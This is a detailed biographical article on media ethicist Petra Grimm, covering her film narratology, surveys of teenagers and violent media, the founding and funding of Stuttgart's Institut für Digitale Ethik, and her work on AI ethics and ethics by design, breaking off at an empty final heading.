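# Petra Grimm: media ethicist and co-founder of the Institut für Digitale Ethik in Stuttgart

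## What did Petra Grimm study and teach before she turned to digital ethics?

Petra Grimm, born in Munich in 1962, is a German media scholar who trained in film. She became a professor in Stuttgart in 1998 and helped found the Institut für Digitale Ethik (IDE), an institute for digital ethics, there in 2014. The press first turned to her as an expert because of her studies of teenagers and violent videos. Later, in *An Internet Without Ethics Cannot Function*, the Goethe-Institut asked her a broader question, whether the digital world needs new ethical standards.

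In 1998 Grimm joined the Hochschule der Medien (HdM), or Stuttgart Media University, which is a university of applied sciences. In Germany these institutions prepare students for particular occupations, with a good deal of project work, and usually appoint professors who have worked for some years outside academia. Research universities have traditionally awarded the doctorates. Weisshaupt and Kammerer, who run a degree course at the HdM, write in *Vorgestellt* that it has about 5,500 students and is the largest media university in Europe. Koch (2022), in another article headed *Vorgestellt*, describes students operating cameras and packaging machines and doing projects with partner companies alongside their theory.

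Media ethics studies which norms should govern how media are made, spread and used, such as whether a newspaper may print a photograph of a dying man, or what a video platform owes a twelve-year-old. Ethics differs from morality itself. Grimm (2024), in *Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, defines ethics as the theory that reflects on morality, and counts among its tasks diagnosing the effects of digitalisation and justifying moral standards.

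Much of Grimm's work on film draws on semiotics, the theory of signs. Müller and Grimm (2016), in *Narrative Medienforschung*, divide it into two parts. The first is about sign systems. It covers which signs a system contains, what they mean, how they combine and when people use them. Their example is ordinary language. The German word "Baum" means a plant with a trunk and leaves, syntax determines how it combines with other words, and whether people say that someone at table "speist" (dines) or "spachtelt" (tucks in) depends on social convention. The second part is about what people make out of signs, up to a whole film with its speech, pictures, music and gestures. A film's meaning depends on how the story runs and which things appear in it as opposites, as well as on the individual signs.

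### Munich and Kiel

According to the author note in *gewalt im web 2.0* (2008), by Grimm, Rhein and Clausen-Muradian, Grimm studied German at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich with an emphasis on film philology, the close reading of films, along with communication science and theatre studies. She took her doctorate there in 1994 with a dissertation entitled *Filmnarratologie*. From 1991 to 1998 she taught at the University of Kiel as a contract lecturer, in the institute for modern literature and media and in the institute of education.

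From 1994 to 1998 she also worked outside the universities, as head of programme supervision at the Unabhängige Landesanstalt für Rundfunk und neue Medien (ULR), a state broadcasting regulator in Kiel. Such a regulator checks whether broadcasts comply with the law, which is different from interpreting a film. The work may have contributed to her later interest in norms, but the author note gives only the job title and dates.

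Grimm's *Filmnarratologie* was published in Munich in 1996. Its subtitle describes it as an introduction to the practice of interpretation "am Beispiel des Werbespots" (using the example of the commercial). Film narratology is the study of how films tell stories. Nowak (2016), in *Theorie filmischen Erzählens*, lists its usual topics as how characters interact, which plot patterns recur, how a film turns a chain of events into the version viewers see, and from whose perspective. Commercials are convenient for teaching these topics because a class can go through a thirty-second spot shot by shot, and many spots still tell a complete story, in which somebody lacks something and the product supplies it. Their values are also easy to see, since an advertiser has to show what a better life would look like.

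Nowak lists the book in a long bibliography beside standard authors such as Christian Metz and David Bordwell, which shows little more than that specialists know of it. Markus Kuhn's *Filmnarratologie* of 2011 is a different work. Müller and Grimm still recommend the book twenty years on, as a film-specific supplement to a general method for analysing media. They take the general method from Michael Titzmann, who published on structural text analysis in 1977. The analyst looks at what a text presents as equivalent or opposed, and at what its maker chose over possible alternatives. Done properly, this reveals the worldview and the scale of values that a story conveys, including values that no character states.

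A researcher can use this method to show that a commercial presents thinness as a condition of happiness, but the method can't settle the ethical question of whether a station should broadcast that commercial to children.

### Professor, ethics officer and dean

Grimm's chair in Stuttgart was in media research and communication science. Franz Steiner Verlag's *Petra Grimm*, a short profile by the publisher of her book series, lists her teaching field as media ethics and narrative media research, at bachelor's and master's level. She became the HdM's ethics officer in 2000, two years after she arrived, and dean of the faculty of Electronic Media in 2006. She still held both offices in March 2009. The profile also lists the Landeslehrpreis, the teaching prize of the state of Baden-Württemberg, without giving the year.

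At the Hochschule der Medien (HdM) in Stuttgart, Grimm started the Medienethik-Award (META), which students give every year to journalists for ethically reflective reporting. According to the HdM's *META Booklet*, the criteria include whether a piece is relevant to what people or societies do, and whether it conveys values such as fairness, tolerance or justice. To choose the winners, students have to read journalism closely and judge it.

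### Violent videos on phones and online

Her research on violence began with television. In 2005 she published a study with Katja Kirste and Jutta Weiß on violence in television programmes, paying special attention to how real or fictional the scenes were. This is a narratologist's question, but it also matters for the protection of minors. Grimm and colleagues later cited this study for the view that real or realistic violence carries the greater risk for children.

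In 2007 Grimm and Stefanie Rhein, a researcher at the Ludwigsburg University of Education, published *Slapping, Bullying, Snuffing!*, a study of violent and pornographic clips on teenagers' phones, based on a telephone survey. "Happy slapping" was the term at the time for beatings filmed on a phone and shared. *Literatur zum Thema*, a digest of research on the subject from the Austrian edugroup, reports that 93 percent of respondents had heard of phone videos with problematic content, 72 percent knew of happy-slapping videos, and 42.5 percent had seen one. Older teenagers were more likely to have seen one (50 percent of those aged 16 to 19, against 28 percent of those aged 12 and 13), as were boys (49 percent, against 35 percent of girls). The share was also higher among pupils at the Hauptschule, the least academic type of secondary school, than at the Gymnasium, the most academic (55 percent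 against 35). As motives for keeping such clips, 86 percent of respondents gave entertainment and 84 percent showing off.

These numbers need some care. They come through a book by Anne-Kathrin Lange, and edugroup introduces them by mentioning both the Grimm and Rhein survey and the 2006 JIM study, another German survey of young people. Edugroup gives no sample size, so readers cannot work out a margin of error. Knowing of a video is also a weak measure, since teenagers can hear about one on the news or in the playground. None of the figures measures how many young people had filmed or taken part in a beating.

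The second study, on violence and bullying on the internet, is dated 2008, but Grimm presented its results in early March 2009. Six state media authorities commissioned it, led by Lower Saxony's (NLM) and including the one for Schleswig-Holstein, where Grimm had been a regulator. The study's design is much easier to judge than that of the first. Between 24 September and 23 October 2007, a polling firm telephoned 804 German-speaking young people aged 12 to 19, of whom 744 used the internet, and weighted the answers by sex, age and federal state.

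| Answer | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen web pages with violent content | 25% (boys 33%, girls 16%) | 744 internet users |
| Knew friends or classmates who had seen such pages | 47% | 744 internet users |
| Had seen images from horror films | 82% | 186 who had seen violent pages |
| Had seen filmed beatings of strangers | 51% | 186 who had seen violent pages |
| Had seen photos or videos of war, torture or executions | 42% | 186 who had seen violent pages |
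| Learned of violent pages from friends | 70% | 186 who had seen violent pages |
| Had an unpleasant experience by e-mail, messenger or chat | 34% (girls 47%, boys 22%) | 744 internet users |
| Found photos or videos of themselves online without consent | 12% | 744 internet users |

If we treat the sample as a simple random one, the 25 percent figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. For the questions that only 186 people answered, the margin is closer to seven points.

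The 25 percent is probably too low. Grimm and colleagues suspected that many respondents did not count comic violence, violence that a story justifies, or serious accidents as violence. They also expected some to give the respectable answer, so they asked about friends and classmates as well, and 47 percent said yes. But that figure can't be taken as the true share, because one boy known for visiting such pages can lead all his classmates to answer yes.

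The figure was 12 percent among 12- to 13-year-olds and 36 percent among 18- to 19-year-olds. It differed little by school type: 24 percent at the Hauptschule, 29 percent at the Realschule (the middle type) and 22 percent at the Gymnasium. Results for the phone clips had shown a clear gradient by school type, so education alone does not explain both sets of results on violent viewing.

Young people who knew violent pages spent an average of 144 minutes online each weekday, compared with 124 for the whole group. This could reflect a craving for violence, but more time online also means more chances to come across such a page, and half of the 186 said they had got there by accident or by mistyping an address. A survey that questions people only once cannot separate these explanations or show whether watching violence makes anyone violent.

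The survey covers bullying in less depth than the book's subtitle suggests. It asked about unpleasant experiences in general, including "annoying people" who write nonsense. The most common complaint was sexual innuendo or harassment, which more than one in five girls online had experienced. Three quarters of those with a bad experience had talked to someone about it, usually friends (85 percent), less often parents (29 percent) and rarely teachers (1.5 percent). The low figure for teachers is awkward for anyone planning to tackle the problem through schools.

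To study bullying and motives, the researchers relied on nine group interviews with 43 young people in six federal states between November 2007 and June 2008. Heads of youth centres assembled most of the groups to the researchers' specification, which favoured older boys because the survey had shown them to be the most likely viewers of violent material. Only six of the 43 were girls. The interviews therefore cannot provide percentages for the wider population. The researchers used them to learn how teenagers find such material, how they feel when they watch it and how they tell real footage from staged.

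Group interviews can also discourage participants from speaking openly, as happened in one session in Schleswig-Holstein. A 13-year-old boy, whom the researchers call Murat, said he found violent clips cool. The others promptly told him off and kept making fun of him, and he spoke less from then on. The interviewers later talked separately with him and one friend, and he described looking for a "kick". Participants in other groups may have kept similar things to themselves. In another group, Jonas, a 16-year-old Gymnasium pupil, argued about violent content in terms of human dignity and respect, so some interviewees were already doing media ethics without calling it that.

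After the findings, the book has a chapter on what the protection of minors requires and another on the law. The legal chapter classifies violent content and online harassment under the German criminal code and the states' treaty on youth protection in the media, and covers the question of when a provider is liable. Clausen-Muradian, the third author, is a media lawyer. Reinhold Albert, the director of the NLM, concluded in the foreword that parents and others responsible for raising children needed more media education. More than half of the minors surveyed had said that nobody at home ever checked which sites they visited.

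On 17 March 2009 the university's press office offered Grimm to journalists as an expert on violence in the media. Hochschule der Medien Stuttgart's *Medienwissenschaft/ Expertin* (2009) cites the phone study and the internet study as the basis for that offer. A third study, on pornography, followed in 2010. NLM's *Zusammenfassung Web 2.0* reports that a large share of boys and young men aged 13 to 19 knew and used sexualised web content, and that any harm depended heavily on their surroundings and media literacy.

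### The series with Rafael Capurro

While producing these surveys, Grimm also edited a book series called *Medienethik*. She started it with Rafael Capurro, a philosopher and information ethicist who was her colleague at the HdM. Franz Steiner Verlag in Stuttgart publishes it. In March 2024 Grimm said the series was twenty years old, so it began around 2003 or 2004. The volumes grew out of symposia on media ethics at the HdM, and their contributors come from media studies, the social sciences, law and philosophy.

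The seventh symposium, in December 2007, dealt with computer games. Grimm's telephone survey on internet violence had closed in October, and the group interviews were under way. IxTheo, a theological bibliography, lists the resulting publication under *Grimm, Petra 1962-*. Its title is about whether computer games pose new challenges for ethics. Another title listed there describes violence on the internet as "eine medienethische Herausforderung", a challenge for media ethics. Grimm was collecting survey and interview data on these subjects at the time, but here she dealt with what makers, platforms and viewers ought to do.

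The dates suggest that Grimm combined analysis with judgement rather than moving from one to the other. She supervised programmes for a regulator from 1994, became ethics officer in 2000 and had the series running before either of the two youth studies appeared. The series brought in philosophers and lawyers, who argue for standards, alongside media scholars who could describe what was on the screen. It had reached twelve volumes by the time the IDE opened in January 2014.

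## How was the Institut für Digitale Ethik founded, and who has led it?

Grimm, the media lawyer Tobias O. Keber and the communication scholar Oliver Zöllner opened the Institut für Digitale Ethik (IDE) at the Hochschule der Medien Stuttgart (HdM) on 13 January 2014. According to the HdM's press release *Neues Dialogforum* (19 December 2013), they wanted the institute to be a forum where media scholars, media professionals and people in media policy could talk to one another, and the central place for advice on media ethics.

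Revelations about surveillance prompted the institute's founding. Since June 2013, newspapers had been publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), about how the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ collected data. The three professors wrote that people had become more alert to the dangers of media, most recently through the debate about Facebook and this spying. They also thought that media ethics deserved to be better established as a research field in the German-speaking countries. The debate made the plan more urgent, but the HdM had already been holding symposia on media ethics for more than ten years.

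In early 2014, the institute introduced itself at greater length in the journal *MedienWirtschaft*, with more emphasis on business. It argued that many people give up their data in exchange for seemingly free services, and that the business models behind these services are often opaque. It set out eight fields of work. Two, hurtful communication and harmful content, continued Grimm's earlier research on bullying and violent videos. Others went well beyond that research, such as unequal access to the internet, electronic waste and degrading conditions in phone factories. The list did not include artificial intelligence, but a later, undated flyer from the institute put "AI and connected technologies" last among six challenges. By 2025, AI was the subject of the institute's annual conference and several of its research projects.

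The opening day began at eleven with an invitation-only conference on anonymity and transparency in digital society. Speakers from several disciplines discussed what makes up a person's identity online and where anonymity is useful, as in online role-playing games, or possibly a hindrance, as in journalism. The ceremony followed at half past five. Rafael Capurro, Grimm's partner in the *Medienethik* book series, and Dieter Dörr, a media lawyer from the University of Mainz, gave the two keynotes. Thomas Langheinrich, president of the state media regulator LFK, gave a welcoming address.

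These three also sat on the first advisory board, together with Alexander Filipović, a media ethicist at the Munich School of Philosophy. The board included a regulator, and Grimm herself had worked for one in Kiel. The LFK was still helping to pay for the institute's conference in 2025.

### Founder or co-founder?

According to both texts from the time of the opening, three professors led the IDE jointly ("gemeinschaftlich"). People often call Grimm its founder, but in the headline of the press release the founder is the HdM. The joint leadership lasted. The German flyer lists a "Leitungsgremium" (leadership committee), which the institute calls its "Board of Directors" in an English version. Franz Steiner Verlag, in its profile of Grimm, calls her "Leiterin" (head), as does Grimm in lecture slides from March 2024. The title is accurate but leaves out her colleagues.

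It is safer to call Grimm a co-founder than the founder, because neither founding text records whose idea the institute was. She arguably deserves the largest share of the credit, since the institute took over projects she had started or helped to start, including the book series and the student prize META, and the press release gave her telephone number as the contact.

The IDE is also commonly described as the first of its kind, but the region varies by source. In 2013 the HdM claimed it was the first in the German-speaking countries. The interviewer for the Goethe-Institut called it "the first one in Europe" in passing in the opening question. Hochschule der Medien Stuttgart's *Forschungsbericht 2025* (2026), the university's annual research report, describes it as the first in Germany.

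The claim about Germany is the easiest to believe, and the one about Europe is the hardest, because the interviewer gave no grounds for it and Grimm neither repeated nor corrected it in her answer. All three claims also depend on what counts as the same kind of institute, since there could be an older centre for computer ethics or information ethics that covers many of the same topics under another name. The institute tends to use such superlatives, and in its flyer it also calls the *Medienethik* series the only one on media ethics in Europe.

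### Zöllner, Keber and Henning

All three founding heads taught on the HdM's degree course in media business. Oliver Zöllner also teaches at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, according to *Digitale Ethik*, a handbook he edited with Grimm and Trost. At the opening, he said the institute would concentrate on digital media to sharpen the profile of media ethics and start a public debate about opportunities as well as risks. Communication scholars study how people use and interpret media, which complements Grimm's analysis of the stories themselves.

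Zöllner also brought a link to broadcasting, as he is responsible for the LFK's grants to HORADS, the university radio station where students train. These grants included €100,000 for the station and its training courses in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 he was supervising a doctoral thesis at the University of Geneva on the physics and metaphysics of the Swiss banknote, and he gave a talk on the ethics of learning languages with AI.

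Tobias Keber brought expertise in media law to the institute's leadership. Grimm had previously turned to an outside media lawyer for her book on internet violence. Debus and Sicko (2022), in *Landesdatenschutzgesetz Baden-Württemberg*, a commentary on the state's data protection act, list Keber among the contributors as professor of media law and media policy in the digital society.

A year later he was in charge of enforcing that act. On 25 May 2023 the state's data protection authority announced that parliament had elected him commissioner for data protection and freedom of information, as DataGuidance reported in *Baden-Württemberg* (2023). He succeeded Stefan Brink on 1 July, according to the detectives' union BDK in *Tätigkeitsbericht des LfDI 2022* (2023). The commissioner checks whether public bodies and companies in Baden-Württemberg comply with data protection law.

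Two weeks after he started, he took part in a discussion at the authority on whether the EU's data protection regulation was ready for AI (Hochschule Pforzheim, *Die Zukunft des Datenschutzes*, 2023). The authority's next annual report, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), came out under his name.

It is less clear exactly when he left the IDE. Institut für Digitale Ethik's *Pflegeroboter, E-Rezept, Medizindaten* (2023), the flyer for its conference on 21 June 2023, still listed him alongside Grimm and Zöllner. The conference took place ten days before he took office. If he left when the new job began, Grimm and Zöllner ran the institute alone for twenty months. In 2025 he returned to the conference as commissioner to speak about the data protection and AI laws that apply to schools and universities.

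Clarissa Henning, a former doctoral student of Grimm's, joined the leadership on 1 March 2025. Until 2023 the HdM could offer doctorates only together with a research university, so Grimm supervised Henning's thesis at the HdM and the University of Passau awarded the degree. The thesis was published in 2025 as *Jugend im Film*, a book about how films construct youth as a phase of life and what this reveals about cultural change. It combines film narrative and young people, the two subjects on which Grimm had built her career before 2014. The leadership now consisted of three scholars of media and communication, so Henning's arrival did not replace Keber's legal expertise.

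### Research, teaching and practice

In 2014 the institute divided its work into three "pillars". Research covered empirical studies and expert opinions. Teaching included courses at the HdM and in schools, as well as advice to decision-makers. Practice consisted of recommendations that people could act on. The institute placed its contributions to new legislation between teaching and practice.

In one course listed in the later flyer, students act out a debate in the Bundestag, the German parliament, on five current questions of internet policy, each arguing from a political party's position. In another, a "think tank", they develop future scenarios from trends they can already observe. Master's students plan and carry out their own empirical projects on digital ethics.

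The institute was also considering a certificate for media products and services, which it nicknamed "Medienethik-TÜV" after the German inspection bodies that test whether cars are roadworthy. Providers could have displayed the certificate if their service passed. There is no sign of it in the institute's later accounts of its work. The flyer does include a certificate called "Ethikum", but lists it under teaching, next to courses and student projects, so it looks like a qualification for people, as does the AI certificate that HdM students could earn by 2025. The product certificate probably never got beyond an idea. It would have been demanding to run, because someone would have had to define a pass mark for ethics and test services again whenever they changed.

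The closest thing to such a seal is the META, which the institute calls a "Qualitätssiegel" (mark of quality). It applies only to the individual pieces of journalism that win.

### How students judge the META

The META is older than the institute. Students gave the 22nd award in June 2026, so if they have given it every year, the first was in about 2005. The course behind it won the state teaching prize in 2011.

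Each round of the prize has a theme. For 2025 it was children and young people in the digitalised world, and for 2026 "KI-Transformationen" (AI transformations). According to the institute's programme for the 2026 conference, *Die verlockende Leichtigkeit der KI* (2026), 51 students analysed and assessed radio and television reports on the theme over a winter and a summer semester. They used the "MediaCharta", a catalogue of criteria written for the prize. The main criteria are whether a report makes its audience reflect, whether it distinguishes carefully between the interests and arguments involved, and whether it brings out why the subject matters ethically and socially. The prize has one category for television and one for audio, and members of the student team give the speeches in praise of the winners.

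All of these criteria leave room for judgement, and two juries could well rank the same reports differently. This matters less in a teaching exercise than it would for a product certificate, because the students have to give reasons for their choice. The institute says its long-term aim is to make the students, as future media professionals, sensitive to ethical questions in their own productions. Finding out whether this works would require following up with former jurors some years into their jobs.

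### The annual conference

The students present the META at IDEepolis, the conference that began with the opening in 2014. The conference was invitation-only then and is now free to anyone who registers. Its topics have changed with the technology. In 2023 it dealt with care robots, electronic prescriptions and medical data, and in 2025 with AI in schools and universities.

The 2025 meeting, for example, opened with two keynotes, according to the programme from the Institut für Digitale Ethik. The speakers were Ulrike Cress, a psychologist who directs the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, and Judith Simon, who teaches ethics in information technology in Hamburg. Keber, Zöllner and others then gave short talks. After the prize-giving, the audience split into two parallel discussions, one about schools and one about universities, and then met again to compare results. The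 HdM presented this as a new, interactive format.

Cress argued that chatbots could help learners by letting them ask questions, get feedback and clear up misunderstandings. She also warned that people often adopt what voice assistants and AI tools tell them without checking it, as studies at her institute had found, and that pupils who let AI do their writing may lose basic skills. Well-prepared learners stand to gain most, so the gap between them and the rest could widen. This account comes from IWM's *AI as an educational vehicle?* (2025), which dates the conference to 19 June. The HdM, which hosted it, gives 24 June in both its event description and its funding table, and is more likely to be right.

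### Staff and money in 2025

The research report for 2025 lists eleven people at the IDE, including the three professors. Grimm had supervised Henning's finished thesis and was supervising four more doctoral candidates, three of whom (Jan Doria, Anne Martin and Marcel Schlegel) worked at the institute.

Most of the research money came through projects with partners. German funders often want technical projects to examine their ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and the HdM reports that the IDE has a good reputation as a partner for this work. In the project ZEN-MRI, for example, it worked with Ulm University, a Fraunhofer institute, the city of Ulm and a robotics company. An ethicist in such a consortium can raise objections while engineers can still change the design, but depends on the same grant as the engineers.

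The Hochschule der Medien Stuttgart breaks its outside funding down by project. These entries involve the IDE:

| Project | Subject | Project leader at the HdM | End of funding | HdM income in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEN-MRI | Robots in public spaces | Grimm | 28 February 2026 | €200,779 |
| KoodiKo | Citizens' participation in municipal planning | Grimm | 31 August 2025 | €74,698 |
| IDEepolis and META | Conference and prize | Grimm | 24 June 2025 | €3,425 |
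| IKID | Interdisciplinary teaching about AI | David Klotz | 30 November 2025 | €503,361 |
| SHUFFLE | Digital accessibility in higher education | Gottfried Zimmermann | 31 December 2025 | €466,982 |

The three entries under Grimm's name add up to about €279,000, or 5 percent of the HdM's €5.7 million in outside funding. The institute's real share was larger because it also did part of the work in IKID and SHUFFLE, but the table does not divide those sums among the teams. The federal research ministry funded ZEN-MRI, KoodiKo and IKID, and a foundation for innovation in university teaching funded SHUFFLE. The conference and the prize had a combined budget of only €8,150 in 2025, which came from the LFK, the city's business development office, private sponsors and others.

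A fifth research project, GEI§T, on synthetic voices in news production, ended in September 2025, so all five research projects in the institute's own chapter of the report were due to finish by the end of February 2026. This leaves new leaders with little ongoing research, although the HdM chose the IDE as one of seven research groups to receive internal funding in 2026. The institute also plans to offer more training for teachers, because Baden-Württemberg is introducing a school subject that combines computer science and media education.

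### Grimm's retirement

In June 2025 Grimm welcomed the conference audience as one of the institute's three heads. The programme for 17 June 2026 lists her as "Prof. Dr. em.", an emerita, and names Henning and Zöllner as the heads, so she must have retired between those dates. The HdM's research report, which the university approved on 12 February 2026, still lists her as a professor without the "em.", which suggests that she retired in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence, though, because a report on 2025 may list the people who worked there that year.

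The institute scheduled her farewell for a conference on how living with AI systems affects people. Questions in the announcement included what it means when people treat chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and whether it is too tempting to have a term paper written for you when doing so is so easy. Other scheduled speakers included the American philosopher David Gunkel, on whether writing has a future, and Jessica Szczuka of the University of Duisburg-Essen, on sexual and romantic relationships with chatbots.

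Grimm's own keynote was titled "KI-Transformationen – Ethische Perspektiven und digitale Mündigkeit". "Mündigkeit" is the ordinary German word for legal majority, but since Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment it has also meant the capacity to use one's own understanding without someone else's direction. Digital "Mündigkeit" is the capacity to judge and act for oneself in digital life, which a student doesn't exercise when letting a chatbot write a paper.

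The META also passed from Grimm to Zöllner. Grimm introduced the prize-giving in 2025, and the 2026 programme listed Zöllner, as head of the META project, to do so.

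## What do her main publications say about ethics and AI?

Grimm's writing on AI grew out of a method for analysing stories that she first used on commercials. *Narrative Medienforschung*, a 2016 textbook by Müller and Grimm, describes three uses for the method. Researchers can analyse a single film or news report. They can compare many stories from a public debate and reconstruct their shared pattern, which the book calls a meta-narrative. They can also ask people to recount their experiences, then analyse the transcripts much as they would a film.

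The book extends its method from films to politics by analysing meta-narratives, using Pegida, a German anti-Islam protest movement, as its worked example. Müller and Grimm quote the literary scholar Vera Nünning, who explains that such stories persuade because they suggest reasons for events even where the narrator states none. For example, someone who says that a factory bought robots and then closed its canteen suggests a cause without having to defend it. An analyst can spell out the suggestion, and others can check that reading against the text, but the method doesn't establish whether the robots had anything to do with the closure.

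By 2024, Grimm was using "narrative ethics" for three related activities: examining the values in stories, teaching moral reflection through stories, and studying what people value by listening to their own stories.

### Individuals and systems

Meanwhile, she and her colleagues at the IDE were defining digital ethics as a field. In 2019 Reclam published *Digitale Ethik. Leben in vernetzten Welten*, a small-format collection of essays that Grimm edited with Keber and Zöllner. It soon went through several editions, and from 2022 Germany's federal agency for civic education distributed a licensed edition.

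The handbook *Digitale Ethik*, which Nomos published in 2024, has a preface by Capurro, an introduction and 49 chapters. It covers Confucian, Zen Buddhist and Latin American approaches as well as the standard Western theories, although the editors concede that most of their contributors come from the German-speaking world. Grimm's own chapters are about narrative ethics and the image of the human being.

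In their introduction, Grimm and colleagues distinguish "Ethik im Digitalen" (ethics in the digital world) from "Ethik des Digitalen" (ethics of the digital world). The first deals with individuals, such as someone who feels dependent on a smartphone. The second deals with systems: how companies design them, what effects they have, and what politicians and infrastructure owners are responsible for.

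Many problems involve both individual choices and decisions made by companies or society. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay has made an individual choice, but a company decided how the chatbot responds to such requests. Distinguishing the two keeps people from treating every problem as a matter of self-control. The editors give surveillance as an example. Technology companies record what individuals do, and society can come to accept this as normal, at which point one careful user can change very little.

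### Prometheus and Pandora

In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. Pandora opens a container and lets out the evils of the world. In slides for a lecture in March 2024, Grimm sorts the public stories about AI under these two names and labels each story with the kind of transformation it describes. She returned to the theme in an essay published in 2025. Her labels can be arranged like this:

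| Kind of transformation | Prometheus narratives | Pandora narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Epicurean (presumably comfort and pleasure) | Loss of control and autonomy |
| Economic | Efficiency | Job loss |
| Evolutionary | Extension and optimisation of humans | |
| Conservative | Healing | |
| Fundamental | Transhumanism (technology changes human nature itself) | Surveillance, destabilisation, war |

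The economic row arguably describes one event from two perspectives. A firm that needs fewer clerks tells a story about efficiency, and the clerks tell one about losing their jobs. The scheme is good at bringing out such differences, but it doesn't indicate how likely any of the stories is to come true. A story labelled Pandora is also not necessarily a myth; for military AI, Grimm's slide refers to a *Time* article about the war in Ukraine.

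Her alternative is a "golden digital middle way", neither too much nor too little. She calls for value-based AI that secures autonomy, freedom, privacy and justice, for competition among providers, and for training in ethics. She says AI should be useful to citizens and nobody should treat people as machines.

The idea of a middle way recalls Aristotle, who placed courage between cowardice and recklessness. But he also held that some acts, such as theft and murder, are wrong in any amount, and the same may be true of some uses of AI, such as secretly scoring citizens. Grimm's list of rights is therefore more useful than the idea of a middle way, because a right can rule out a use altogether.

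The same slides contain a risk matrix for generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. One axis separates risks to society from risks to individuals and organisations. The other separates risks inherent in the system from risks posed by people who use it to do harm. The risks include false information, loss of skills, stereotyping, cultural exclusion, breaches of privacy, hate speech, fraud and disinformation that destabilises politics.

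Some of these risks are easy to place in the matrix. Phishing needs a fraudster, whereas a model can reproduce stereotypes from its training data without anyone intending it. False information is harder to place because a system can produce it by accident, but a propagandist can also request it deliberately. The distinction matters for policy because prosecuting offenders doesn't prevent errors that the system makes by itself. The matrix sorts risks but doesn't estimate their probability or severity, so it cannot be used to rank them.

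### Ethics by design in five phases

Grimm gives her fullest account of how to put values into technology in *Ethics by Design* (Mönig, Grimm and colleagues, 2025), a report published as volume 28 in a series from the DRZE, the German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences. Julia Maria Mönig wrote the first part, on the concept and its critics, and Grimm alone wrote the second, on methods and limits.

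Ethics by design means working out the relevant values before and during development, then testing the product against them. Grimm traces it to value sensitive design, an approach that the American researcher Batya Friedman made known in the 1990s. Researchers using that approach combine clarifying concepts, studying the people affected and examining the technology. In Grimm's view, existing versions of ethics by design neglect how to find out people's values, how ethicists and developers should talk to each other, and how to develop and simulate alternative designs. She proposes using stories to address all three, since a value such as transparency stays abstract until someone describes a situation in which it is missing.

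The process starts from ten values: human dignity, autonomy, privacy, freedom, transparency and explainability, justice, health, truth and truthfulness, security, and sustainability. Grimm makes concrete demands for each. For justice, she says a human should review automated decisions that seriously affect someone's life and have the final say. For transparency, she says developers should counteract the tendency to see AI as human.

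A team then goes through five phases:

1. Ethical and legal screening. The team works out which values matter for the product, say a health app, and which laws apply. It develops scenarios with the people affected and looks for hidden attitudes and for conflicts, such as security against self-determination.
2. Awareness and attitude. The team uses stories to convey these results to everyone involved, so that they see the product from other people's positions and form an attitude of their own.
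3. Development of the design. The team thinks through possible uses. It may draw a "futures wheel", which sets out the consequences of a change and then the consequences of those. It also fixes the criteria for judging the design.
4. Evaluation and steering. The team assesses the risks and its answers to them, and develops alternative designs if necessary.
5. Optimisation. The team builds the findings into a detailed design and tests prototypes.

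The results of any phase can lead the team to return to an earlier one. Grimm expects narrative interviews to capture people's real attitudes and behaviour rather than the opinions they think others want to hear. This is optimistic because people also adapt their stories to their listeners, as her own group interviews about violent videos had shown.

The IDE turned parts of the process into free software. With ELSI-SAT, which Grimm, Keber and Simon Wiest developed in 2019 and 2020, researchers answer up to 57 questions about a planned project. The program adapts the questions to earlier answers, marks the risks in traffic-light colours and produces a document for the grant application. The team had analysed 53 guidelines and reduced their values to five: care, avoidance of harm, autonomy, justice and transparency.

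A second version, for health and nursing, followed between 2021 and 2023. Its developers put less weight on scoring and more on case stories and reflection. This was probably sensible, since a good score on a form that applicants fill in themselves is weak evidence of what the finished product will be like.

Grimm, Keber and Müller developed a method for companies called "Start-up with Ethics Compass" and published it as a workbook in 2021. They first interviewed 18 start-ups about their founding. They also had them invent a fictional nanny app and work through the positions of everyone it would affect. The founders said ethical questions should come up while a company is being founded or even earlier.

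### A car that overrides its driver

*Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018) tested a car that takes control from a human driver without warning. Grimm and Susanne Kuhnert were the co-authors from the IDE, and others came from Ulm University and the engineering company Bosch. The study was part of KoFFI, a publicly funded German project on cooperation between drivers and automated cars. It predates Grimm's account of the five phases, but it illustrates the kind of conflict that screening should reveal, in this case between the driver's safety and self-determination.

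The researchers wanted to know whether drivers would accept such a system, in which situations, and how the car should explain itself. They also asked whether people have a consistent idea of the driver's role in an automated car. They recruited 12 women and 12 men from Bosch and Pforzheim University of Applied Sciences. Twenty of the 24 were under 40, and all but one rated their affinity for technology as high or very high.

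Each participant drove two routes in a simulator built around a BMW cockpit. On one route, a police car sped across a junction just as the driver set off, and the automation braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, the researchers asked drivers to take a picture and write a message on their phones, so that they missed a sign. The car then braked hard and turned left to spare them a detour. During the interventions, half the participants heard beeps and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

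After each drive, participants rated how demanding it was on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. In the emergency, the average was 39.0 with beeps and 37.8 with speech. On the detour route, it was 58.3 with beeps and 52.3 with speech. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.79 and p = 0.51). But with only twelve people per group and answers that varied so widely, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 20 points, so it can't show that beeps and speech are equally demanding. The higher scores on the detour route are also hard to interpret because, as the researchers noted, those drivers were busy with their phones.

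The IDE contributed five open questions about autonomy, responsibility and trust at the end. Maurer and colleagues found discrepancies in the participants' views of automated driving and thought future development would have to address them. *Guardian angel*, a later work on the same system, describes the result as a "dissonant view", especially of the driver's autonomy.

Further studies followed because the process required feedback loops. In *Playing Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Scatturin and Rukzio had participants decide when the system should intervene against another driver, so that drivers' confidence in their own abilities would not distort the answers. Grimm was not an author of that study.

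In the DRZE report, Mönig calls KoFFI a successful case of ethics by design. The partners exchanged views, added ethical questions to their empirical studies and revised the table of values they had drawn up at the start. Mönig and Grimm wrote the project's ethical recommendations, so Mönig is not an independent judge. Her evidence also concerns how the partners worked and does not show whether they built a different car as a result.

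### A quiz about privacy

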